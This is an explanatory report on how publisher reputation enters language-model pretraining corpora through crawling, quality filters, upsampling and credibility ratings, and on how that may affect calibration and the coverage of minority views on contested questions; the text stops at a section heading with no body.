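# Reputation-weighted pretraining and a language model's calibration on contested questions

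## Reputation weighting, contested questions and calibration

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and its developers choose what to include and in what proportions. Many of their methods favour publishers with a good reputation, or text that resembles what those publishers print. Reputation weighting covers all such methods, which remove, down-weight or repeat documents according to the publisher's reputation or a stand-in for it.

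Giving reputable sources more weight in pretraining should reduce the number of errors a model picks up. A medical journal, for example, is right about medicine more often than an anonymous web page. But well-regarded publishers also tend to print what most experts already believe, and sometimes most experts are wrong. When does reputation weighting make a model's confidence a better guide to whether its answers on disputed questions are right, and when does it suppress a correct minority position?

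### How a source gets its weight

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did come next gets a slightly higher probability in future. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. A false sentence trains the model in the same way as a true one, and the effect of each depends on how often it appears and in what context. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers turn into an assistant through post-training (later training on instructions, preferences or rewards).

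A corpus is the text used to train a model, and the data mixture is the share of that text that comes from each source. Ordinary corpora combine structured, factual text such as Wikipedia with casual social media posts, as Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used a simpler mixture in *A Language Model from 1913*, training a model only on English text from 1700 to 1913. Of their 54 billion tokens, 97.7% came from digitised books in Harvard's libraries, 1.7% from British Library books, 0.36% from parliamentary debates, 0.13% from Royal Society papers and 0.07% from Old Bailey court proceedings. Generations of Harvard librarians had in effect ranked publishers for this corpus, although the researchers did not set out to do so.

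Developers who want to change a source's influence can remove it, sample it less often or repeat it. Removal can discard most of the text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a filter for English left 28.2% of a pool of web text, and another filter left only 2.1%. Developers who remove that much often repeat what remains because they run short of text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) repeated its filtered Arabic text ten times when the filter had kept 10% of the original, and five times when it had kept 20%.

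One formula covers all three operations. If source *i* holds $n_i$ tokens and has weight $w_i$, its share of what the model reads is

$$s_i = \frac{w_i n_i}{\sum_j w_j n_j}$$

A weight of 0 removes a source, a weight between 0 and 1 keeps only part of it, and a weight above 1 repeats it. The same weights can shrink a minority position's share of the training text on a dispute by very different amounts, depending on where its defenders published. Suppose a corpus holds 100 documents of equal length on some dispute. Highly rated publishers printed 90 of them, all for the majority position, and obscure publishers printed the 10 that defend the minority position. If training uses the first group twice and samples the second at half its natural rate, the minority's share falls from 10% to 2.7%. If highly rated publishers had printed five of the 10 minority documents, the share would have fallen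 only to 6.5%.

Reputation is what people think of a source, and they can be wrong. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of which sources language models favour when facts conflict, borrows a distinction from older research on credibility between presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a type of source, such as a government office or a social media account, and reputed credibility, which rests on the reports of third parties. Ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, measure reputed credibility, and *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) used them to pick 100 web domains each of low, medium and high credibility. Each grade applies to a whole domain, so a careful article on a poorly rated site gets the same mark as the site's worst articles. Choosing the measure is also a judgement.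 Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, list the definition of a quality filter, the rule or classifier that decides which documents stay, among the places where developers' values get into a model.

### Three kinds of contested question

A contested question is one on which informed people or sources disagree, and it matters a good deal what they disagree about.

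Some disputes concern facts that nobody has yet established, such as what caused the collapse of the Bronze Age societies or whether seed oils cause systemic inflammation. Each question has an answer, and better evidence might one day reveal it. Both examples come from *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which includes an automated audit for models that answer such questions without hedging.

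Other questions are contested only in public debate. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tests models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, where public scepticism persists despite a strong scientific consensus. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, separates disagreements solely among experts from disagreements between experts and a significant part of the public. Michael Hand, a philosopher of education, proposed a stricter test in 2008 for deciding what schools should teach as controversial. Under his "epistemic criterion", an issue does not qualify if the argument on one side is contrary to reason. Hand defended the criterion against its critics in *Revisited* (2026).

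That criterion works well as long as the experts are right. It can fail a correct minority, because whoever decides whether to rule out its argument will probably consult the same journals and institutions that a reputation weight favours. If experts dismissed a view too early, the question is classed as settled, and a model that gives the view no credence scores well until the experts change their minds.

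Questions of value have no underlying fact that could settle them. Many political questions are part value and part fact, including the example in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), which asks for the best way to reduce income inequality. In an imagined survey, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that puts 99% of its probability on the minimum wage misrepresents those people. But the 55% is a headcount. It is not the chance that the minimum wage is the right answer, and as far as the choice turns on what people want, no later discovery will mark it right or wrong. (Economists can study what each policy does to incomes, and that part is an ordinary question of fact.)

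Calibration compares confidence with correctness, so it applies to questions of fact, whether or not experts have settled them. For questions of value, only viewpoint coverage is measurable, meaning the share of existing positions that a corpus contains or that a model can state accurately. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that methods built around correct answers transfer poorly to subjective judgements, because much of the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

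Coverage can also mean more than one thing. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from arguments on many sides, adopts targets that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024. An "Overton" answer lays out the whole range of reasonable positions, a steerable model can argue whichever position the user requests, and a distributional model gives each position about as often as the relevant population does. A model can meet one of these targets and miss another. According to *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), a model may favour one perspective by default and still be fully able to present the others when instructed. A test of coverage therefore has to request the minority position explicitly, because the default answer alone doesn't show whether the model is unable to present that position or just favours another.

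### Calibration in numbers

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that this is a property of a whole set of answers and is separate from accuracy. Take 100 questions of which a model gets 70 right, and suppose its confidence behaves in one of three ways:

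| Confidence | Right answers | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 70 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% on every question | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on half, 50% on the other half | 45 of 50, and 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.17 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

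$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. A model that gives every answer the same confidence can have a perfect ECE, and so can a model that distinguishes its safer answers from its guesses, but their Brier scores will differ. This matters especially for disputed questions, because a model could reach an ECE of zero by attaching the same mild doubt to every dissenting view, strong or weak. ECE also changes with the choice of bins. For scale, the best of 15 frontier models tested in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a Brier score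 of 0.103.

### Where to read a model's confidence

Both formulas need a confidence figure, which can be obtained in several ways. The most direct is to use the probability the model assigns to its answer, which for an answer of several tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step. Another is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "80% sure". A third is to infer confidence from the answer's wording. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) converts hedges such as "probably" and "might" into scores, using a dataset in which people rated how much confidence each expression conveys.

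These signals can disagree within a single model, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask researchers to state which one each evaluation tests. Users see only the text. An assistant's overconfident prose need not come from its pretraining corpus, because post-training often harms calibration even as accuracy rises. The base model's token probabilities are therefore better evidence of a pretraining weight's effect than the assistant's prose.

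In medicine, a model's internal activity can contain information that its answers do not. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, gave 22 models short clinical claims that had been graded for how strongly the evidence supports them. A simple statistical readout of the models' internal activity recovered the grade better than chance in every model, but the models did no better than chance when asked to state it. The signal came mostly from the claims' wording and did not carry over to new topics, so calling it hidden knowledge of the evidence would overstate the result.

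Of these signals, wording is the least closely tied to calibration. The audit in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* assumes that a well-calibrated model hedges on at least 67% of contested topics, and it tests this by counting hedging markers. This is a reasonable standard for how a model should phrase its answers, but it can't show calibration in the strict sense because it doesn't check whether the answers are right.

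### Scoring confidence while the truth is unknown

The harder input is correctness. On a question that is still open, nobody can fill in $y_i$.

One way around this is to use expert opinion as the standard. If 80% of specialists favour one explanation and a model gives it 95%, the model is 15 percentage points more confident than the field. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, had models guess the confidence labels on 300 statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The statements came from a collection of 8,094, each labelled by the scientists who wrote it. They ran the same test on 1,053 substances and exposures, using the International Agency for Research on Cancer's grades for how strong the evidence is that each is a cancer hazard.

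The method works only if expert confidence is itself well calibrated. Reading a share of experts as a probability also requires that the experts judged independently and from comparable evidence. A model could score well by remembering or looking up what the panel wrote, so the method measures something slightly different from the model's own confidence. With web search, accuracy on the climate labels rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. The IPCC largely leaves "very low confidence" statements out of its final reports, so the positions with the least support hardly appear in the test. Most importantly, comparison with experts cannot detect when a minority is correct, and a model that gave a correct minority more credence than the experts did would score worse.

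Alternatively, one can take disputes that have since been resolved and ask what confidence a model would have had beforehand. In these cases $y_i$ is known, and the minority was sometimes right. Tayebi Arasteh's collection includes 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them, which shows that a claim can appear strongly supported and still be false. But a set made only of reversals would favour any model that automatically gives established views low confidence, so a fair test also needs disputes in which the dissenters turned out to be wrong.

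Testing a model on questions that have already been resolved assumes that the model has no access to the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain how easily this assumption fails. Stated cutoff dates for training data are unreliable, and the choice of questions can leak the answer. For example, a tester in 2025 might use an old question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question has already been resolved, the answer must be no. A list of "resolved scientific controversies" could give similar hints, because controversies that faded away are less likely to be included.

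Training only on old text is the cleanest way to prevent leakage of later knowledge, and this was part of the motive for the 1913 model. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editorial notes, but concede that they cannot rule out leakage. They also cite Talkie, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff, which correctly identified the US president of 1936. Even without leakage, this approach would still assume that disputes since settled by evidence resemble those that remain unsettled.

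### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of the effects of reputation weighting. Researchers would need to train two models that differ only in whether their corpus is explicitly weighted by publisher reputation. They would then measure both models' calibration on disputed facts, and their coverage of viewpoints on both disputed facts and questions of value.

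Some work comes close to testing how reputation weighting affects calibration on contested questions. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares data mixtures by how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, but on general capabilities rather than contested questions. Higuchi and colleagues pretrained models with and without labels describing where each text came from, and examined calibration error in an appendix, but their texts were strings from artificial grammars, which make no contestable claims. Training matched models on different corpora is clearly feasible. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the release page for the Talkie models, lists a twin with the same architecture and amount of training computation, made for controlled comparisons between vintage and modern models. Those two corpora differ in date, so the effect of publishers' reputation remains untested.

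## How a publisher's reputation enters a training corpus

Developers usually build a web corpus in stages. A crawler downloads pages, filters discard most of them, and a sampling schedule sets how often the model trains on the rest. A publisher's reputation can affect every stage, and the effects multiply. Suppose a crawler collects twice as large a share of a well-regarded site's pages as of an obscure site's, a filter keeps three times as large a share of those, and the model trains on each remaining page twice for the well-regarded site and once for the obscure one. The well-regarded site then has 12 times the weight per published page.

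### Which pages the crawler collects

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) reports that the Mozilla Foundation examined 47 language models and found that 64% used at least one filtered version of the archive.

Common Crawl's staff avoid judging content, but they still have to choose pages, because the web is far larger than anything they can store. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed two of them. In August 2023 their database listed 25 billion addresses, and they stop a monthly crawl at around three billion pages. Since 2017 they have relied almost entirely on harmonic centrality to decide which addresses to visit. Common Crawl gives the formula as

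$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{d(v,u)}$$

where $d(v,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest route between the domains *v* and *u*. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds a half, and so on. A newspaper with 1,000 sites one link away and 10,000 sites two links away gets 6,000 points from them. A specialist newsletter with 10 and 500 gets 260. High-scoring domains are more likely to enter a crawl, and the crawler takes more of their pages.

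Harmonic centrality is a crude measure of reputation. It treats all linking sites equally, whereas Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from important sites. Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality because it is harder for spammers to inflate. Neither measure accounts for why people link, so a blogger who links to a study to attack it raises the host site's score as much as an admirer would. A widely discussed fringe site can therefore outrank a sound but little-known journal.

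Common Crawl's crawler is documented to visit central sites more often, but how much this favours them in training data is uncertain. Burns, who works at Common Crawl, says search-marketing consultants reason that more visits give central sites a larger share of the archive and then of the training data. Neither effect is documented. Common Crawl warns in its December 2025 crawl statistics that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented by number of pages, because the crawler obeys publishers' restrictions and tries not to overload their servers. Developers also delete duplicate pages, which cancels part of the benefit of repeat visits.

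### Selection by popularity

OpenAI wanted cleaner text than Common Crawl offered for GPT-2, which it announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), so it used pages linked from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on links. Radford, Wu and colleagues named the resulting corpus of about 40 gigabytes of text WebText in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. According to *WebText Background*, the documentation for an open re-creation called OpenWebText2, OpenAI took every page linked from a Reddit submission with a score of 3 or higher up to December 2017, then removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages. People often call this a three-upvote rule, but a Reddit score is upvotes minus downvotes.

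The rule selected individual pages by their Reddit score, regardless of who published them. The threshold was low enough that a small, sympathetic community could get a fringe article included, and an article with a score of 3 then counted as much as one with 3,000. Whether a minority position was included therefore depended more on its audience on Reddit than on its standing among experts. Baack objects that Reddit's users are largely homogeneous and include many members of toxic communities.

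### Classifiers that learn from reference text

Votes exist for only a small part of the web. For GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a classifier to extend such choices to everything else. They showed it WebText, Wikipedia and books as good examples and unfiltered Common Crawl pages as the contrast, and it learned which words tend to distinguish the two groups. It then gave each new page a score *s* between 0 and 1. The filter kept a page if a random number, drawn from a Pareto distribution, exceeded 1 − *s*. With the setting they chose, the probability of keeping a page works out as

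$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

A page that scored 1 always stayed. One that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of staying, one that scored 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and one that scored 0 had a 0.2% chance. The random element was meant to let in some pages unlike the reference text.

The reference texts have a good reputation, but the classifier scores a page on its vocabulary, and therefore its style and subject, not on who published it. It can accept a polished essay defending a false theory and reject a correct but clumsy forum post. Baack repeats an earlier researcher's warning that applying such a classifier too aggressively selects pages that only superficially resemble good text.

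Other developers used different reference sets. For Pile-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl, the research group EleutherAI used pages that Reddit users had upvoted. In *LLaMA*, Touvron and colleagues (2023) trained their classifier to recognise the kind of pages that Wikipedia cites. Wikipedia's editors choose sources partly for their reliability, so these citations reflect a judgement of reputation, but the classifier could learn only how the cited pages read.

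More recent filters depend even less on who published a text. FineWeb is a cleaned English subset of Common Crawl from the company Hugging Face, and FineWeb-Edu is the part of it that a classifier rates as educational. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), a large language model scored half a million snippets for educational quality on a scale from 0 to 5, and FineWeb-Edu's makers trained a smaller model to predict those scores from the text. A school worksheet and a university lecture can therefore both score well, whoever hosts them. FineWeb-Edu keeps text that scores 3 or more, which in the paper's samples was 8.3% of FineWeb's tokens on average before 2022 and 9.7% since.

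*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of selecting training data. The researchers trained a classifier on answers to instructions, many of them written by GPT-4, and on popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, then kept the 10% of pages it scored highest. In their tests, this reference set produced better models than Wikipedia or an imitation of GPT-3's mix. On standard benchmarks, text that explains clearly was a better reference than text from esteemed publishers. Those benchmarks mostly have agreed answers, so the result is only weak evidence about contested questions.

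Score-based selection was still normal in 2026, and the Arabic experiments described earlier relied on it. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) sorted web pages by topic and quality score, and repeated high-scoring pages more often. These pipelines give a publisher more weight when its pages resemble the reference text, so any advantage for reputable publishers is indirect.

### Repeating favoured sources

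Reputation has a more explicit effect when developers pick a source by name and repeat it during training. Brown and colleagues sampled datasets more often if they considered them better. GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and an enlarged WebText 2.9 times, but covered only 44% of the filtered Common Crawl text. Wikipedia supplied 3 billion of the 499 billion available tokens, or 0.6%, but 3% of the tokens used in training. Common Crawl supplied 82% of the available tokens and 60% of those used in training. Touvron and colleagues later trained on Wikipedia about 2.45 times over and on books about 2.2 times.

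Wikipedia's policy on due weight asks editors to cover each viewpoint in a dispute in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, and to leave the views of tiny minorities out of most articles. A developer who repeats Wikipedia in a training corpus therefore applies a second reputation weight to text that already contains one.

| Method | What raises a page's weight | Reputation itself, or a stand-in |
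|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl's crawler | Links around the whole domain | Reputation, measured as connectedness |
| WebText | A Reddit score of at least 3 | Popularity of the page |
| GPT-3's filter | Resemblance to WebText, Wikipedia and books | Style and subject |
| LLaMA's filter | Resemblance to pages that Wikipedia cites | Style and subject |
| FineWeb-Edu | A predicted score for educational quality | Style and subject |
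| DCLM | Resemblance to clear answers and explanations | Mostly style |
| Repeating Wikipedia or books | The developer's choice of source | Reputation |

### Explicit credibility ratings

Developers could use ratings of the publishers themselves instead of proxies. NewsGuard, which sells such ratings, has journalists score news sites on nine criteria worth 100 points in total. A site earns 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and 12.5 for correcting its errors. Another 25 points depend on disclosures about its owners, advertising, management and authors. These disclosures are useful to readers, but a site can make all of them and still be wrong about a scientific dispute.

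Journalists can rate only so many sites, so researchers have tried to predict ratings for the rest. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assembled monthly maps of the web, each with at least 45 million domains and about a billion links. Its target scores came from an earlier collection of 11,520 domains, which combines ratings from six expert sources into one number between 0 and 1. That number is the first principal component, the weighted combination of the six ratings that captures the most variation in them. The best model used each site's text and its links over three months. Its average error was 0.107, compared with 0.167 for always guessing the average score, and its largest error was 0.515, more than half the scale. GPT-5-mini, given only a site's name, had an average error of 0.162, barely better than always guessing the average.

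Kondrup and colleagues also gathered a much larger set of 662,575 domains with yes-or-no labels, and their best model labelled 85% correctly. But nearly 650,000 of these came from lists for detecting phishing, the use of fake sites to steal passwords. When they trained a model only on the misinformation labels, it labelled 47% of the full test set correctly, no better than chance. The 85% mostly measures how well the best model tells fraudulent sites from legitimate ones, and a legitimate publisher can still be wrong about medicine.

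The expert ratings cover at most one in 3,900 of the domains in the December 2024 map. A developer who wanted to weight a whole web corpus by credibility would therefore depend mostly on predictions from text and links, so style and popularity would again affect the weights.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) took a simpler approach in *CRED-1*. They merged two public lists of dubious sites into 2,672 domains and gave each a score between 0 and 1. The site's category, which ranges from 0 for "fake" through 0.5 for "mixed" to 1 for "reliable", has a stated weight of 0.5. If the two lists disagree, the score uses the lower category. A rating from one of the lists and the number of fact-checks against the site have weights of 0.15 each, and popularity and the site's age have weights of 0.05 each. These weights add up to 0.90, and when a signal is missing, its weight is added to the category's.

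Older sites score higher, which is odd because Loth and colleagues found that the sites in their collection had a median age of 14 years and concluded that age is not a strong sign of misinformation. Half of the domains are in the "mixed" category, meaning they publish some factual reporting alongside biased or misleading material, so a single grade for the whole domain describes them poorly. Loth and colleagues report no error rate, and they warn that absence from the list doesn't make a site reliable. Most entries come from an index that relies on Media Bias/Fact Check, so that website's mistakes carry over into the list.

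None of the published pretraining filters described above uses ratings like these. Baack's account of typical filtering methods lists language detection, keyword rules, classifiers and deduplication, but no credibility ratings. Baack also notes that OpenAI and Meta, citing competition, disclosed nothing about the pretraining data for GPT-4 and Llama 2. Leading companies could be using such ratings without outsiders knowing.

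### ANML: reputation written into the formula

The most explicit proposal comes from Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, who object that ordinary training gives a Nobel laureate's data the same weight as an anonymous stranger's. Their method, short for Attribution-Native Machine Learning, gives each training example *i* the weight

$$w_i = q_i \times v_i \times r_i \times T_i$$

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. Verification, *v*, describes the data: 0.80 to 0.90 for a peer-reviewed publication, 0.90 to 0.95 if an independent party has reproduced it, 0.20 to 0.30 if only the contributor vouches for it, and 0.05 to 0.10 after a retraction. Reputation, *r*, describes the contributor: 0.70 to 0.90 for an established one with a good record, and 0.30 to 0.50 for a newcomer. *T* shrinks with age at a rate that depends on the field, halving after about 700 years in mathematics and after about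 seven in fast-moving machine learning. If *q* and *T* are equal, values from those ranges give the following weights:

| Contribution | *v* | *r* | *v* × *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established contributor, peer-reviewed | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Newcomer, independently reproduced | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Established contributor, no outside check | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Newcomer, no outside check | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

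The established contributor with a peer-reviewed result gets almost seven times the weight of the unverified newcomer. Independent reproduction raises the newcomer's weight from 0.10 to 0.37, above that of an established contributor whose work nobody has checked. Evidence can therefore partly make up for a lack of reputation, though a dissenter has to persuade someone to attempt the reproduction.

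The remaining factor, *q*, measures agreement. For each example, the software computes the gradient, the change that the example would make to the model's internal numbers. It then adds up the squared distances to the *k* most similar gradients:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

*q* is near 1 when the total is small and near 0 when it is large. This rule comes from Krum, a method for ignoring faulty machines when many computers train one model together. It works well when outliers are faults, but a correct dissenting claim can also be an outlier. Suppose the newcomer's claim conflicts with most of the data and gets a *q* of 0.3, while the established contributor's claim agrees with its neighbours and gets 0.9. The weights become 0.03 and 0.61, a ratio of about twenty to one. The newcomer is penalized both for lacking credentials and for disagreeing. A group of dissenters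 who agree closely with one another may escape the second penalty, because *q* depends only on the nearest neighbours.

Zahn and colleagues found that multiplying the factors is risky when the trust signals are poor. On a dataset of 178 wines, with 30% of the labels deliberately wrong, they varied how well *v* × *r* tracked the true quality of the data. When the signals were pure noise, ANML's error rate was 21.4%, which was 85% worse than using *q* alone. (Another table in the paper gives 79%.) The method broke even at a correlation of about 0.5, and at 0.7, which they call realistic, it cut errors by 40%. They simulated the trust signals instead of collecting them, so the 40% figure depends on an assumption.

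They therefore add a fallback rule:

- If every example has a *v* × *r* above 0.35, the software weights all examples equally.
- Otherwise it checks the correlation between *q* and *v* × *r* across the examples. Above 0.3, it blends the two signals equally.
- At 0.3 or below, it ignores credentials and uses *q* alone.

In tests, this kept the method from doing worse than Krum when attackers faked their credentials. On a contested question, the method could still go wrong in two ways. If reputable sources share a mistake with most of the corpus, *q* and credentials agree, so the rule uses both and favors the mistake. If a few qualified experts contradict a popular error, the two signals conflict, so the rule drops the credentials and follows the majority. A dissenter without credentials does badly whether the rule uses credentials or drops them.

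Another experiment by Zahn and colleagues supports using reputation. They made wrong labels harder to spot by replacing each correct label with one easily confused with it. This reduced the benefit of judging examples one at a time from 57.5% to 16.7%, but raised the benefit of judging whole contributors from 74.3% to 87.8%. A source's record helps most when its individual errors look plausible, as errors in technical writing often do.

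None of these experiments used language. The five datasets had between 178 and 32,561 examples and covered wines, tumours, handwritten digits, forest types and census records. The model was a small network with two hidden layers. On the largest dataset, the improvement over Krum was 2%. The main tests simulated bad data by making labels wrong, so they didn't show whether the method would give too little weight to correct examples that disagree with the majority. Comparing gradients between all pairs of examples in a web corpus would also take far too much computation without approximations.

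### Reputable publishers are blocking the crawlers

All of these methods need the publisher's text, and many reputable publishers now refuse to supply it. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask named crawlers to stay away. Crawlers don't have to comply, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite studies in which those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. By May 2025, 48% of reputable sites and 3% of misinformation sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Popularity explains only part of the gap. The two groups had similar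 blocking practices among roughly the 10,000 most visited websites, but differed among less visited ones.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern in 3,668 news outlets. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% disallowed OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low.

Besides robots.txt, the other main barrier is that some servers refuse to send a page to a visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. These refusals seem more evenly split between reputable and misinformation sites than robots.txt restrictions are. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused them. With another Anthropic crawler's name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The true difference in access is therefore probably smaller than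 the robots.txt figures suggest.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb and found that the share of tokens from outlets with a high factual rating had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26%. One would expect such a fall if these outlets blocked crawlers, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused it. To restore the 2020 share, a developer would have to give those outlets a weight of about 1.8. This would repeat the articles that remained, but would not recover dissenting views that appeared only in the missing ones.

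Meanwhile, the share of FineWeb that passed the FineWeb-Edu threshold rose slightly, as the figures above show. Because news is a small part of the web, a corpus can score better on educational style even as it loses text from outlets with a good factual record, so a developer who tracked only the classifier's scores would miss the loss.

Older archives reduce the effect for now. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that have since blocked Common Crawl from those pages, and developers can still download the old copies. New reporting is harder to get without a contract. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde among the papers that admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while blocking others. So OpenAI and an open project that relies on Common Crawl could apply the same reputation weights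 to recent news and still train on very different text.

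## What quality filters keep and what they remove

Since 2022, several research groups have studied what filters do to a corpus by comparing the pages that pass with those that fail, usually sorting the pages by who wrote them or what they are about.

### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Most web pages contain little information about their authors, but a school's address can be matched to census data on the surrounding area.

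They then ran a regression on the 968 schools with usable records to see which features of a school went with a high average score. With the other factors held equal, a school's average was about 0.01 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, if its county was 14 percentage points more urban, if 17 percentage points more of the local adults had degrees, if homes cost twice as much, or if the school had four times as many students. These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

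In another version of the regression, articles from a county that voted 40 percentage points more Republican in 2016 scored 4.6 points lower, and the effects of home values and rural location were no longer significant. Gururangan and colleagues think wealth and geography are the likelier causes. The variable measures how the county voted, not the opinions in the articles.

Under GPT-3's sampling rule, a small difference in score can substantially change a page's chance of staying in the corpus. By the formula given earlier, a page that scores 0.50 has a 2.6% chance of staying, and a page that scores 0.57 has a 4.0% chance. That seven-point difference is about the same as the gap between an entirely rural and an entirely urban county.

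Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, a difference that would raise a page's chance of being kept from 2.6% to 28%. Doubling an article's length added nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five. Topic also affected the scores of 12,100 essays from an English exam. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while those on whether to travel with a tour group averaged 0.05. The scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks.

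### Reliable and unreliable news

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether the filter gives higher scores to more reliable news. They scored 9,900 articles from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets it rated low. The two distributions of scores did not differ significantly (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, p = 0.085).

Sometimes a result like this only means that the sample was too small. Here the sample was large enough to rule out all but a tiny difference. For samples of size *n* and *m*, the test's p-value is approximately

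$$p \approx 2\exp\left(-2D^2\,\frac{nm}{n+m}\right)$$

which gives a *D* of about 0.019. Wherever a developer had set the threshold, the share of articles that passed would have differed by at most about two percentage points between the two groups.

Some of the high-scoring articles were plainly false. One, which scored 0.93, said the German government was starving unvaccinated people by having shops refuse them food. Another, which scored 0.98, claimed that members of a global elite want to "cull the masses". GPT-3's rule would have kept pages with those scores 54% and 84% of the time, respectively.

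A source's style (how its text reads), standing (its reputation) and reliability (how often its claims are true) are different properties. GPT-3's reference texts had good standing, but the classifier was trained only to distinguish their style from that of ordinary web pages, not to distinguish accurate news stories from inaccurate ones. It will therefore keep pages from an unreliable news site if they read like newspaper articles.

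Style can go with standing, and standing with reliability, without style going with reliability. If the first two correlations are *a* and *b*, the third can lie anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If a filter's scores correlate with reputation at 0.6, and reputation correlates with reliability at 0.6, the correlation between the filter's scores and reliability can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. A filter built from reputable text may select reliable text, but someone has to check whether it does.

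A weakness of the news test is that the ratings describe outlets, and nobody checked individual articles. Poorly rated outlets also print accurate stories, so scores might differ more between true and false claims than they did between the two groups of outlets. But a third-party rating is itself a measure of reputation, so the filter didn't even favour news outlets with a better reputation for accuracy.

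### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

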